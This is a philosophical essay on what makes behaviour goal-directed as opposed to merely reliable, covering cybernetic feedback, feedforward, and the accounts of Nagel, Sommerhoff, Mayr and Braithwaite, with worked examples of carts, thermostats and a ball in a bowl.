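# Goal-directed or merely reliable: error-correction and independence in purposive behaviour

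## Reaching an end reliably and being directed at it

Goal-directed systems are those whose behaviour is organised towards an end, such as a goose flying north to its breeding ground, an embryo growing into an adult or a torpedo homing on a ship. The study of ends and purposes is called teleology and dates back at least to Plato. Much of its difficulty comes from things that repeatedly reach the same end although hardly anyone would say they were seeking it. Water runs downhill, and a pendulum comes to rest at the bottom of its arc. Such systems are reliable, meaning that they reach the same end in nearly every run under the conditions they have met so far. Philosophers still disagree about whether goal-directedness requires anything more than reliability and, if so, what.

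McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, observe that a thrown ball deflected by a gust of wind does not return to its original path. It lands wherever the throw and the gust together carry it. They contrast this with a bacterium in a food gradient, where food becomes steadily more concentrated in one direction. The bacterium constantly strays from a straight line, partly because the water drags on it and partly because it steers crudely, swimming straight for a while, tumbling into a random new direction, and swimming straight again. But the straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising, so over many runs the bacterium drifts towards the food. It does so whatever knocked it aside, as long as it is still in the gradient.

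Suppose a small carriage runs on a rail with a buffer at the far end, and a ratchet lets it advance one notch at a time but never slip back. The carriage reaches the buffer in every run, while many bacteria never reach the food. Yet the carriage looks like a much worse candidate for a goal-directed system than the bacterium, though it would be the better one if arrivals were what counted.

A system's goal is the end state towards which its behaviour tends, whether or not the system represents that state. A perturbation, or disturbance, is an outside influence that pushes a system off its course or changes its circumstances. A deviation is a departure from a course that leads to the goal. It may follow a perturbation or come from inside the system, as when the bacterium tumbles the wrong way. Error-correction is a change in behaviour that reduces a deviation and occurs because of it. A second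 gust that happened to blow the ball back on line would reduce the deviation, but it would not be error-correction because the deviation did not cause it.

Two further terms, persistence and plasticity, come from Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) and from the essays on teleology that the philosopher Ernest Nagel published as a book in 1979. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course towards the goal after a perturbation. Plasticity is the tendency to find such a course from many starting points. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) describes the homing torpedo as having both. The noise of a passing pod of whales may draw it off course, but it turns back towards the ship once the noise is gone, and it finds the ship whether it is launched from the south or from the west. Bedau reports in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that Nagel used both terms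 slightly more broadly, so that plastic behaviour could also reach the goal by alternative paths, and persistent behaviour could cope, within limits, with trouble inside the system as well as outside it.

The course need not run through physical space. A mammal's kidneys and muscles hold the water content of its blood near 90 per cent. When a long drink raises it or heavy sweating lowers it, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, which brings the water content back to that level.

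The thrown ball lacks persistence. It is harder to say what the carriage lacks, since it never goes off course. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) see this as the trouble with such systems, because words like "aim" and "try" imply that things could have turned out otherwise. Most acorns end up as squirrel food, and a lion misses the gazelle more often than it catches it. If every acorn became an oak no matter what, there would be no point in saying that acorns aim at anything. This is persuasive about how people use the words, but the frequency of failure cannot be what matters. A lion on a lucky streak is still trying, because it could fail and it swerves when the gazelle does.

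### Having a function and having a goal

The carriage has a function, because somebody built it to reach the buffer, but that doesn't give it a goal. A function is what a thing is for. A hammer is for driving nails and drives them very well, but it pursues nothing. The same goes for parts of animals. As Okasha (2022) remarks in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. He is drawing on the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that processes and activities can have goals but static features can't. Not every process is goal-directed, either. Nagel denied that the knee reflex is, though it is very regular and firmly built in.

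When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two are usually the same. Attracting mates, for example, is both the function and the goal of a bird's dance. But they can differ. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright discussed freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. He said experiments with artificial light show that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant, while its function is to secure a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong, and that the benefit is more likely to be something like escape from predators, but he accepts the distinction. The plankton respond to light, but natural selection favoured the response for a different benefit, which need only vary along with the light.

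We discover the plankton's goal by changing the light and watching whether they change depth. No such experiment on a hammer would reveal a goal, however useful the hammer was to its maker.

### What a system does and how it does it

Behavioural accounts of goal-directedness look at what a system does, for instance whether it gets back on course and from how many places it can reach its end, while mechanistic accounts look at the parts inside it and what they respond to. Lee and McShea count Sommerhoff as a behavioural theorist, along with R. B. Braithwaite, who in 1953 made plasticity the distinguishing mark. They count Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow as mechanistic theorists, whose 1943 paper required negative feedback, in which signals from the goal modify the behaviour. Mayr, who required an internal programme, is also a mechanistic theorist.

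Nagel's account is hard to classify as mechanistic or behavioural. Lee and McShea treat him as a mechanistic theorist because he traced persistence and plasticity to parts that respond to changes in one another. Okasha describes him as looking for a purely behavioural definition, and Bedau calls persistence and plasticity behavioural signs. Both readings have some basis, since Nagel identified goal-directed systems by their behaviour and explained that behaviour by their organisation.

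Neither approach has won general agreement. Behavioural accounts count too many things as goal-directed. A ball in a bowl, for example, returns to the bottom after every nudge and from any side, but few philosophers want to call it goal-directed. Mechanistic accounts can exclude the ball by requiring the right kind of mechanism, but those that rely on feedback alone have trouble with goals that do not exist. Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that people have searched for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail, and no signal can come back from an object that is not there. Okasha gives a more ordinary example, a salmon whose home stream has dried up.

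Part of the dispute comes from mixing two questions: how we can tell whether a process is goal-directed, and what makes it goal-directed. Nagel objected to Mayr that nobody observes the programme inside an organism, so our judgements about its goals must rest on something else. Okasha replies that the two questions are distinct. The reply seems right, and it allows behaviour such as persistence and plasticity to be good evidence of goal-directedness without being what goal-directedness consists in. Babcock and McShea use persistence and plasticity this way, as signature behaviours rather than as a definition.

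### Why a record of successes does not settle it

If a log records only whether each run succeeded or failed, a long series of successes is compatible with nearly any explanation, including pure chance. Lee and McShea note that a point wandering at random along a line or over a flat grid will eventually reach any given spot, unless boundaries or repelling forces prevent it. Surroundings can also produce success. A bacterium near the edge of a dish with food at the centre will tend to move towards the food whether or not the food attracts it, because the edge blocks many of the other moves.

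A log of undisturbed runs also does not show what would have happened if something had gone wrong. A small robot that steers towards a lamp at the buffer would produce the same log as the carriage, as long as nobody interfered. If somebody set both machines down a little to one side of the rail, the robot would drive to the lamp while the carriage stayed where it was. Nor could anyone tell from the log alone whether the robot was heading for the lamp, the buffer or the warm end of the room. Somebody would have to move the lamp to find out. Okasha argues more generally that a process's actual behaviour heavily underdetermines its goal. He accepts that considering hypothetical behaviour may help, but he would rather look inside the system.

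A poor record, for its part, does not rule goal-directedness out. Lee and McShea devised a measure of persistence that makes this vivid. Count the moves that a system makes, N, and the moves among them that bring it closer to the goal, G. Let R be the probability that something moving at random in the same surroundings would make a good move. Persistence is then

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

which comes to 0 for a random mover and 1 for a system that never takes a wrong step. They applied the formula to recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a channel with a steady gradient of a chemical attractant, counting each half-second of swimming as a move. In one stretch of the channel 13,748 of 26,303 moves went up the gradient, or about 52 per cent. With R at one half this gives a persistence of 0.045, and most of the channel gave values of around 0.04. So a standard example of a goal-directed organism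 goes the wrong way nearly half the time. In a log of a hundred moves one could hardly tell it from a tossed coin.

The formula yields no value for the carriage. The ratchet permits only forward moves, so anything moving at random under the same constraint would also go forward every time. R is therefore 1, and the fraction becomes zero divided by zero. Lee and McShea point out that persistence is undefined wherever the surroundings allow movement only towards the goal. That seems the right result here. The carriage has had no opportunity to make an error, so its flawless record is no evidence that anything in it corrects errors.

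Lee and McShea's measure of plasticity gives the carriage a higher score than it should. They plot the length of the path a system takes against its starting distance from the goal, fit a straight line, and divide 1 by the slope. A system that always goes directly to the goal has a slope of 1 and so a perfect plasticity score of 1. The carriage, started from different notches, would get this score. The bacteria got 0.714 or 0.502, depending on where Lee and McShea drew the finishing line. They acknowledge that the plasticity measure, unlike the persistence measure, does not yet correct for the structure of the space. They also say that neither number can show by itself that a system is goal-directed. The measures are for comparing systems that people already accept as goal-directed.

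Among those systems, at least, goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. In a second demonstration, a person searched forty times with one fingertip for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. Persistence was 0.44 for moves that began within one to two grid units of the source (a unit was about 2.5 centimetres). It was 0.09 at eight to nine units, well beyond the distance of about four units at which the person usually began to feel the warmth. Plasticity was 0.176. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and that it is a composite, since the person scored high on persistence and low on plasticity, while the bacteria did the reverse. These scores are thin evidence for a composite, because Lee and McShea themselves warn against comparing numbers from such different set-ups. Their thought experiment supports the idea better. One person zigzags towards a goal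 in endless tiny steps, almost always getting nearer but very inefficiently; another drifts aimlessly most of the time but occasionally makes a burst of progress straight at it. It would be odd to insist that one of them must be more goal-directed than the other.

Babcock (2023) argues in *Teleology and function in non-living nature* that teleology comes in degrees even among minerals. Bedau argues that the difference between goal-directed systems and others is one of quality, not degree, because no number of added variables would make a pendulum goal-directed. He proposes that goal-directed behaviour must benefit something. Okasha doubts that the usual examples form a natural kind. We learn nothing about how a salamander regrows a limb from how a salmon finds its stream, and perhaps we group the two only because both remind us of someone pursuing an aim.

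Graded measurements do not decide between these views. Malaria, for example, causes fevers of varying degrees, but a patient either has the disease or does not. Lee and McShea allow that some threshold of persistence, or some combination of persistence and plasticity, might turn out to distinguish goal-directed systems from others. The scores could also reflect a yes-or-no fact, namely whether anything in the system responds to a deviation at all.

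## How feedback corrects errors

The idea that a system is goal-directed when its errors control what it does next comes from engineering. Its classic statement is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

### The 1943 classification

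Rosenblueth and his co-authors wanted to classify behaviour by looking only at an object's inputs and outputs, not its structure. An input is any outside event that modifies the object, and an output is any change the object produces in its surroundings. Behaviour is any change of the object with respect to its surroundings. This definition covers almost everything, so they divided behaviour into successively narrower classes.

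"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first separates active from passive behaviour. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the bird steers with energy that stays in the air around it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Otherwise it is purposeless. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague, but holds that voluntary action shows the concept of purpose is needed. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water selects the purpose of getting it to the mouth, and does not command particular muscles to contract in a particular order. Among machines, the paper counts a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful but not a gun, since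 people can just as well fire a gun at random.

Purposeful behaviour divides again according to whether it uses feedback. In the broad engineering sense, feedback means that some of a machine's output returns to it as input. When the feedback is positive, as in some amplifiers, the returning signal adds to the original input. When it is negative, the returning signal depends on how far the object still is from its goal, and it restrains output that would otherwise carry the object past the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because the movement is probably over before a signal about the frog could travel from the snake's eye to its muscles.

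Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow restricted the word "teleological" to purposeful behaviour controlled by error because teleology had fallen into disrepute. People took it to involve a final cause, a later event that somehow brings about an earlier one. Control by error requires no such cause. A torpedo controlled this way turns because it is currently off its line, and it can do so in a wholly deterministic world. The restriction also gave a loose word a definite meaning. But the three went on to declare purposefulness independent of causality altogether. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds this claim odd and suggests that they assigned causes to the study of a thing's inner organisation and purposes to the study of its behaviour. Even so, the claim is hard to sustain, because signals that modify what an object does are causes of its behaviour.

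The paper is also inconsistent about how much feedback purpose needs. It includes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Nahas traces the inconsistency to two uses of "feedback": all purposeful behaviour needs a signal from the goal to start it, but only teleological behaviour needs signals throughout. This explanation fits the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes. It does not fit another of the paper's examples, a light-insensitive machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object. No signal from the object reaches the machine, and any signal that helped direct it went to the person who aimed it.

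Whether behaviour counts as open-loop or closed-loop also depends on the period considered. A single strike by a snake is open-loop, meaning that it follows a fixed course without using information about results. But if the snake misses, it may find the frog again and strike in a new direction, so that the first miss helps direct the second strike. The hunt as a whole is then closed-loop, meaning that it uses information about the gap between the current state and the goal.

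### Round the loop

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do* (2000), explains the feedback loop using a car's cruise control set to 65 miles per hour. A sensor measures how fast the wheels turn and converts this into an electrical signal. A comparator subtracts this signal from a second one, the reference level, which represents the wanted speed. If the car is doing 70, the result is 65 − 70 = −5. The 5 is the size of the error, and the minus sign means the car must slow down. An effector, the throttle, then reduces the fuel. The car slows, the sensor registers the new speed, and the cycle repeats.

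The device has no information about hills or headwinds, but it copes with them, and with a heavy trailer, a leaking tyre or a fouled spark plug, because each of these affects the speed, which is all it measures. The fuel supply has to vary to keep the speed constant, so nobody can predict how much fuel the journey will take. Cziko, following the engineer William Powers, concludes that a control system controls what it senses rather than what it does.

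A system doesn't need a separate part to make the comparison. Nahas describes a thought experiment that Edwin Holt, a Harvard philosopher and psychologist, published in 1915. An imaginary swimming creature has a light-sensitive spot on one side, which drives a fin on the other. With only this spot and fin, it turns in a circle. Holt then adds a second spot and fin, arranged the other way round. Light on one side now turns the creature towards it until the light reaches the opposite spot, whose fin turns the creature back. The creature therefore swims towards the light. The two fins make the comparison by working against each other, and no part of the creature stores a target direction or calculates an error.

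### A cart that must travel ten metres

Suppose a cart has ten steps to travel 10 m. An open-loop cart takes ten steps of 1 m and ends at exactly 10 m. A closed-loop cart measures the remaining gap before each step and covers half of it. It moves 5 m, then 2.5 m, then 1.25 m, and after ten steps the gap is 10 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.01 m, so it ends at about 9.99 m. The open-loop cart is therefore slightly more accurate when nothing disturbs either cart.

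If the floor carries each cart an extra 0.2 m forward at every step, the open-loop cart ends at 12 m, because the drift adds 2 m over ten steps and the cart does not correct for it. The closed-loop cart is at 5.2 m after one step, 7.8 m after two and 9.1 m after three, and it passes the 10 m mark on the fifth. From then on the gap is negative, so its own steps are backwards, but the floor still carries it forward, and after ten steps it is at about 10.4 m.

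The cart would stay 0.4 m beyond the target however many more steps it took. If g is the gap before a step, the gap afterwards is g/2 − 0.2, which equals g only when g = −0.4. At that point the cart steps back 0.2 m and the floor carries it forward 0.2 m. More generally, if a cart covers a fraction k of the gap at each step and the floor carries it forward a distance d, it settles d/k beyond the target, if it settles at all. Even a cart that tries to cover the whole gap every time ends up 0.2 m too far.

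A stronger response makes the leftover error smaller, but it can also make the cart overshoot. Without drift, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − k. With k at 1.5, the cart passes the target on every step, but its error halves each time. With k at 2.5, it goes from 10 m short to 15 m too far, then to 22.5 m short, and the error keeps growing without limit.

Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in a light-seeking machine and likened it to the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets near, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. According to Nahas, Wiener and Bigelow first noticed feedback devices overshooting,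 and Wiener then asked Rosenblueth whether any patients did the same.

The runaway cart responds to every error, yet each response makes matters worse, so it has feedback without error-correction.

The 0.4 m that remains in the milder case illustrates a general limit. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and leading cybernetician, argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that a regulator driven only by error can never be perfect, because it gets its information about a disturbance through the quantity it is supposed to hold steady. The better it holds that quantity steady, the less information it gets, and if it succeeded completely it would have nothing to act on. It can still work very well, since small errors can supply the information that prevents large ones.

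Engineers can remove the cart's leftover error by making the cart add up its past gaps, so that it pushes back harder the longer a gap lasts, until it cancels the drift exactly. Ashby's point still holds, because the cart finds the right correction only by spending some time in the wrong place. If the drift changes, the cart will move out of place again before it recovers.

### Acting before an error occurs

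To prevent an error rather than correct it afterwards, a system needs information before the error occurs. The 1943 classification ends by dividing feedback behaviour into predictive and non-predictive kinds. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this first-order prediction because the cat extrapolates only one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path. An amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it, without predicting. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict either, because the scent gives it information about distance but not timing.

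Their interest in prediction came from the war. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

The cat is still using feedback, since it watches the mouse and revises its course. A feedforward controller instead measures the disturbance and compensates for it before the outcome changes, so it does not use the error at all. Cruise control of the kind Cziko describes cannot sense a hill, but a driver can see one coming and press the accelerator before the car slows down.

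If the open-loop cart has a sensor that measures the floor's drift, it can shorten its steps to compensate. It then takes ten steps of 0.8 m, the floor adds 0.2 m to each, and it ends at exactly 10 m without ever going off course. But if the sensor reads 0.15 m when the drift is 0.2 m, the cart takes steps of 0.85 m and ends at 10.5 m without detecting the error. A cart that covers half the remaining gap at each step and also subtracts the measured drift does better, because feedback corrects most of the error left by the sensor.

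| How the cart is controlled | No drift | Drift of 0.2 m, measured correctly | Drift of 0.2 m, measured as 0.15 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 10 m | 12 m | 12 m |
| Feedback | 9.99 m | 10.39 m | 10.39 m |
| Feedforward | 10 m | 10 m | 10.5 m |
| Feedback and feedforward | 9.99 m | 9.99 m | 10.09 m |

Feedforward compensates only for disturbances that the system can sense and whose effects it has allowed for correctly. Feedback also compensates for unforeseen ones, if they affect the quantity the system measures. That is a good practical reason to expect feedback in most systems that succeed in a changeable world, but it does not make feedback part of what it is to have a goal.

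Feedforward casts doubt on the claim that purpose needs error. A driver who anticipates a hill so well that her speed never drops has not corrected an error in the sense defined earlier, because no deviation occurred that could have caused her response. Yet it would be strange to call her less goal-directed than a driver who let the car slow down and then recovered.

Most drivers learn how hard to press from their errors on earlier hills, but compensation doesn't require past errors, since an engineer could calculate the right amount and build it into a cart that has never gone wrong. A weaker claim seems defensible. A goal-directed system must respond to whatever would otherwise take it off course, but it may detect either the resulting error or, earlier, the cause. The feedforward cart qualifies because it would take longer steps if the drift were weaker. A cart on a fixed schedule of 0.8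 m steps would not qualify, even though it would leave exactly the same tracks on this floor.

### Taylor's criticism and the authors' reply

The first detailed attack on the 1943 paper, Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), targeted its definitions. Taylor pointed out that if behaviour is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever other things move around it. He also complained that the paper never defined "correlation", which he took to have roughly its ordinary meaning, where two things are correlated if they stand in any mutual relationship. On that reading, the paper's definition of a goal excludes very little. A car whose brakes have failed and which drives into a wall reaches a definite spatial relation to the wall under its own power, but hitting the wall was not its goal. A defender of the paper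 could reply that nobody would interpret the crash as directed at the wall, but then the interpretation determines what counts as a goal, not the correlation.

Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, also had a more basic doubt that anyone could pick out a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. This matters for feedback because an error is a gap between a system's state and its goal, so identifying the error requires some idea of the goal. Taylor restated negative feedback without mentioning a goal, as a process in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. That seems too broad, since it also describes the air resistance on a falling stone fairly well.

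Rosenblueth and Wiener, who had co-written the original paper, replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. One of their examples, quoted in *The Things We Do*, is a car chasing a man. They saw no reason to analyse the car's behaviour differently depending on whether a human being or a set of mechanical sensors and controls was steering it. Nahas reports that they also widened their classification to include passive behaviour that is purposeful, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. They criticised Taylor for offering no account of his own. He accepted the criticism and proposed that behaviour is purposeful when an agent desires something and behaves in a way that it believes will bring that about, whether or not it is conscious of the belief or the desire.

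The chasing car partly answers Taylor's deeper worry. If the man dodges left and the car swerves left, and he doubles back and the car turns round, he has good evidence of the car's goal without asking its builder. Whether the goal belongs to the machine or only to its builder is a separate question. Psychologists later used the same principle to test which quantity a system controls. The compass needle is a less helpful example. If a needle swinging north counts as purposive, the concept includes much that philosophers wanted to exclude, and the feedback account has to rely entirely on the narrower class of behaviour under negative feedback. Taylor's account, by contrast, excludes too much. It suits a human driver well but leaves out the bacterium, unless we use "belief" and "desire" so loosely that they merely redescribe its behaviour.

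### Searching for what does not exist

Belief and desire have one clear advantage over feedback because people can want things that do not exist. Scheffler raised this objection using the Holy Grail, and Lee and McShea call it the problem of the missing goal-object. It damages the 1943 account in two ways. The account requires signals from the goal, and it defines a goal as a correlation with another object or event. If the Grail does not exist, it cannot send signals, and a knight who seeks it has nothing to be correlated with.

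Part of the difficulty lies in the phrase "signals from the goal", which fits a torpedo that homes on the noise of a ship but not cruise control. When cruise control is set to 65 miles per hour, the signal comes from the wheels, and the comparator checks it against a reference level inside the device. Near the end of their paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues defined the error better, as the difference between the object's present state and the final state that an observer interprets as its purpose. This definition requires information about the present state but no signal from the final state.

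A defender of feedback can reply that the loop runs through an internal representation of the goal. Cziko's account of control systems supports this reply. The system already contains a reference level, compares it with what it perceives now, and acts on the difference, so a future state does not have to act on the present. Ernst von Glasersfeld makes a similar point in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) about people looking for mislaid car keys, who are guided by past experience and not by a future event.

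Feedback can guide a search without coming from the object sought. A person looking for lost keys opens the drawer, sees no keys, and tries the coat. The signals come from the drawer and the coat, and the person compares them with a memory of the keys. The search would go the same way if a thief had taken the keys. If a search needed signals from the keys themselves, a person would not count as looking for them until they were almost found.

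A knight can look for the Grail in the same way. He compares a cup with the description he has heard, rejects it and rides on. This only partly resembles the control loop. Cruise control produces an error with a size and a direction, whereas the knight learns only that this cup is the wrong one, not where to go next or whether he is getting closer. If a deviation is a departure from a course that leads to the goal, he cannot deviate, because no course leads to the Grail.

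The quest involves plenty of ordinary error-correction. If the knight takes the wrong road to a chapel, he notices and turns back, and the distance to the chapel shrinks. He goes to the chapel because he believes the Grail may be there, and he would change his plans if he learned otherwise. To cover such cases, the definition of a deviation must also include departures from a course that would lead to the goal if the world were as the system represents it.

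This reply departs from the approach of Rosenblueth and colleagues, who had chosen to study only inputs and outputs. An internal reference level belongs to the inner organisation they left aside, so anyone who relies on it has moved from a behavioural account to a mechanistic one. The reply also raises the question of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. The answer is easy for cruise control, whose reference signal stands for 65 miles per hour because the loop brings the car to that speed. No loop will ever bring the knight to the Grail, so feedback can explain how he searches but not what makes it a search for the Grail. His representation must get its content in some other way, perhaps from the stories he has heard.

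The reply also does not apply to every system that steers by feedback. Holt's swimming creature has no stored image of light. In the dark, nothing drives its fins, so it doesn't look for light. Salmon, by contrast, learn the smell of their home stream when young, and can go on comparing other water with that smell even after the stream has dried up. Internal representation seems to be what lets a system pursue something absent, though a system can pursue something present without it as long as signals from that thing keep arriving.

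## Independence between disturbance and response

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite tried to define goal-directedness without mentioning signals or representations. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), he defined the variancy of a system's behaviour as the collection of all sets of circumstances in which that behaviour would end in a given goal. Behaviour is plastic if its variancy has more than one member, and Braithwaite took plasticity to be the mark of goal-directedness. A falcon that can catch a vole from any corner of a field, in still air or in wind, has a large variancy.

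A ball in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever someone lets it go. According to Bedau, Nagel conceded that persistence and plasticity apply to nearly every process that restores an equilibrium. If all these processes were goal-directed, the word would no longer distinguish anything.

More formal language does not remove the difficulty. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) models a goal as an attractor, a state that a system stays in once it gets there. The bottom of a bowl fits this model, but the falcon's meal does not, because the falcon flies off afterwards. Physicists can also derive the laws of mechanics from the principle that a body's path minimises a quantity called action, or at least makes it stationary. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel used this fact against the claim that biology has a special need for teleological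 explanation. It also means that a purposive description of the ball is always available, so having one does not show that the ball has a goal.

### Directive correlation

Sommerhoff had proposed a stricter test in 1950. He thought that in goal-directed behaviour, the system's response has to fit its circumstances. He called this fit directive correlation and defined it with four variables. The first, the coenetic variable (from the Greek for "common"), is an earlier event that affects both the environment and the system's response. The environment and the response are the second and third, and the fourth is the focal condition, the outcome they produce together.

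A response is directively correlated with the environment if the coenetic variable could have taken several values, each of which would have produced a different environment and a response suited to it. Each response must lead to the focal condition in its own environment but not in any of the others.

Suppose a room has to be at 20 degrees at eight in the morning, and its temperature is the outdoor temperature plus whatever the heating adds. A sensor outside takes a reading at six and sets the heating accordingly. The weather at six is the coenetic variable, the outdoor temperature at eight is the environment, the heat added is the response, and a room at 20 degrees is the focal condition. The heating adds 15 degrees if it is 5 degrees outside, and 10 degrees if it is 10 degrees outside.

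| Outdoor temperature | Room if the heating adds 15 degrees | Room if the heating adds 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 20 degrees | 15 degrees |
| 10 degrees | 25 degrees | 20 degrees |

All four combinations are physically possible. A badly wired boiler, for example, would add 15 degrees on a mild morning. Yet only the two combinations that give 20 degrees occur, and the sensor and its wiring explain why.

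Sommerhoff's definition does not require any particular mechanism. The outdoor sensor works by feedforward, but a thermostat inside the room can produce the same pairs by feedback. The equations in *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) show how. Let D be the outdoor temperature, H the heat added and T the room temperature. Then

T = D + H

dH/dt = k(20 − T)

Under the second equation, the heating rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm, at a rate set by k. The heating stops changing only when T is 20. H is then 20 − D, which is 15 when it is 5 degrees outside and 10 when it is 10 degrees outside.

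If the outdoor temperature suddenly jumps from 5 to 10 degrees, the heating is at first still adding 15, so the room is at 25. After t hours the heating adds 10 + 5e^(−kt). With k equal to 1 per hour, the room is at about 21.8 degrees after one hour and 20.2 after three. So even a system that is working properly has the wrong combination of outdoor temperature and heating for a while. The weather affects the heating only through the room temperature, yet *When causation does not imply correlation* shows that in such a system neither the weather nor the heating need correlate with the room temperature. Someone who searched the readings for correlations could easily dismiss the room temperature, even though it connects the other two variables.

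*Final models* (2023) uses a similar example to show how an observer might infer a person's goal from what the heating depends on. Weather and heating are causally independent until someone who wants a warm room controls the switch, which makes the heating depend on the weather. If the person cares only about the electricity bill, the heating depends on the bill and stays independent of the weather. But *Final models* goes too far in holding that heating left on during a sunny day would disprove the explanation that the person wants a warm room. Someone who forgot to turn the heating off may still have been trying to keep the room comfortable.

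### Why the ball fails the test

Nagel took over the independence condition from Sommerhoff and called it orthogonality. It requires that, within certain limits, one variable's value at a given moment be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. Disturbance and response could then each have varied without the other, so their match needs explaining.

A small ball of 100 grams sits in a smooth bowl whose sides curve with a radius of 50 centimetres. When the ball is 5 centimetres from the bottom, gravity pulls it back along the surface with a force of about 0.1 newtons. At 10 centimetres the force is about 0.2 newtons. The ball's displacement fixes the force, so the two always match. In this bowl the ball can't be 5 centimetres out and be pulled back with 0.2 newtons. A table like the one for the room would therefore have two cells that could not be filled.

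Nagel left it unclear which variables have to be independent, and Bedau shows that the answer changes which systems count as goal-directed. If any two variables will do, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the temperature changes its length independently of gravity. So does a pendulum hung from a drifting balloon, because changes in air pressure alter its altitude and so the strength of gravity. Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes both, but it still admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the system that regulates water in a mammal's blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water content and not to each other.

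These examples are a problem for Nagel's wording, but less so for Sommerhoff's definition. A warm day lengthens the rubber band and changes the pull on the bob, but the bob comes to rest directly below its support whatever the band's length, so no length is wrong for that day's weather. The same is true whether the magnet is strong or weak. In the heated room, by contrast, two of the four combinations miss the target. The test is whether a mismatch would have made the system fail, and adding variables to a pendulum does not by itself make such a mismatch possible.

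### Different reasons for the same verdict

Nagel and Mayr denied that the ball is goal-directed, but for different reasons. Nagel's reason was that the restoring force isn't independent of the disturbance. Lee and McShea report a related reason, that the ball has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to one another.

Mayr's reason was that the ball has no programme. He called processes that run solely by natural law "teleomatic", and reserved "teleonomic" for processes that a programme guides. By an organism's programme he mainly meant its genes. Okasha explains that this programme starts the process and encodes its endpoint, and that in higher animals it may be "open", so that learning can modify it. Mayr thought feedback only made such a process more precise, so giving the ball a feedback device but no programme would still not make its motion teleonomic in his sense.

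Nagel replied that Mayr could not consistently exclude processes for being automatic while including the workings of a clock. Okasha worries that the genome is less like a stored set of instructions than Mayr supposed, because genes respond to conditions inside and outside the organism. He thinks an inner representation of the goal is a more promising requirement than a programme. The ball has neither, but many of the processes that Mayr wanted to count may also lack such a representation.

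The cybernetician Francis Heylighen excludes the ball because he counts only systems that stay far from thermodynamic equilibrium as goal-directed. A ball at the bottom of its bowl has no more energy to lose and needs no supply to stay there. A mammal has to keep using energy to hold its body at 37 degrees, and if the supply stops, it cools to the temperature of the air. This criterion captures a real difference between resting and maintaining oneself, but staying far from equilibrium can't be enough for having a goal. The vortex in a draining bath, which Bedau mentions in another context, also lasts only as long as water keeps flowing into it, and few people would say that it is trying to survive.

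Bedau excludes the ball because its return to the bottom benefits nobody. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl, and which stays upright by keeping the marble in the middle. The marble moves exactly as the ball does, but Bedau concludes that it belongs to a goal-directed system because the animal benefits.

The independence condition offers another explanation. When the animal tilts, its muscles have to push back by the right amount and in the right direction, and they could fail to. When the bowl stood on a table, no response had to be matched to a disturbance in this way. Bedau anticipates a reply of this kind and answers that a ball in a bowl could sit inside a very complex solar system without acquiring a goal. This rules out complexity as the missing ingredient, but it doesn't rule out matching, because nothing in the solar system has to fit its response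 to the ball.

### What counts as possible

A thermostat obeys the laws of physics just as a ball does. Given the wiring, the weather and the current state of the heating, only one next step is possible. If "possible" means compatible with everything true of a system, the thermostat has no more independence than the ball.

In *Teleology* (1976), the philosopher Andrew Woodfield raised a closely related difficulty, which Bedau sets out. When goal-directed systems work well, they balance disturbing forces with restoring ones, so their disturbances and responses are not independent. A condition meant to exclude the ball therefore also excludes goal-directed systems such as the thermostat. Woodfield's more general complaint was that behavioural definitions are too broad, and a looser condition would have this fault because it would admit the ball.

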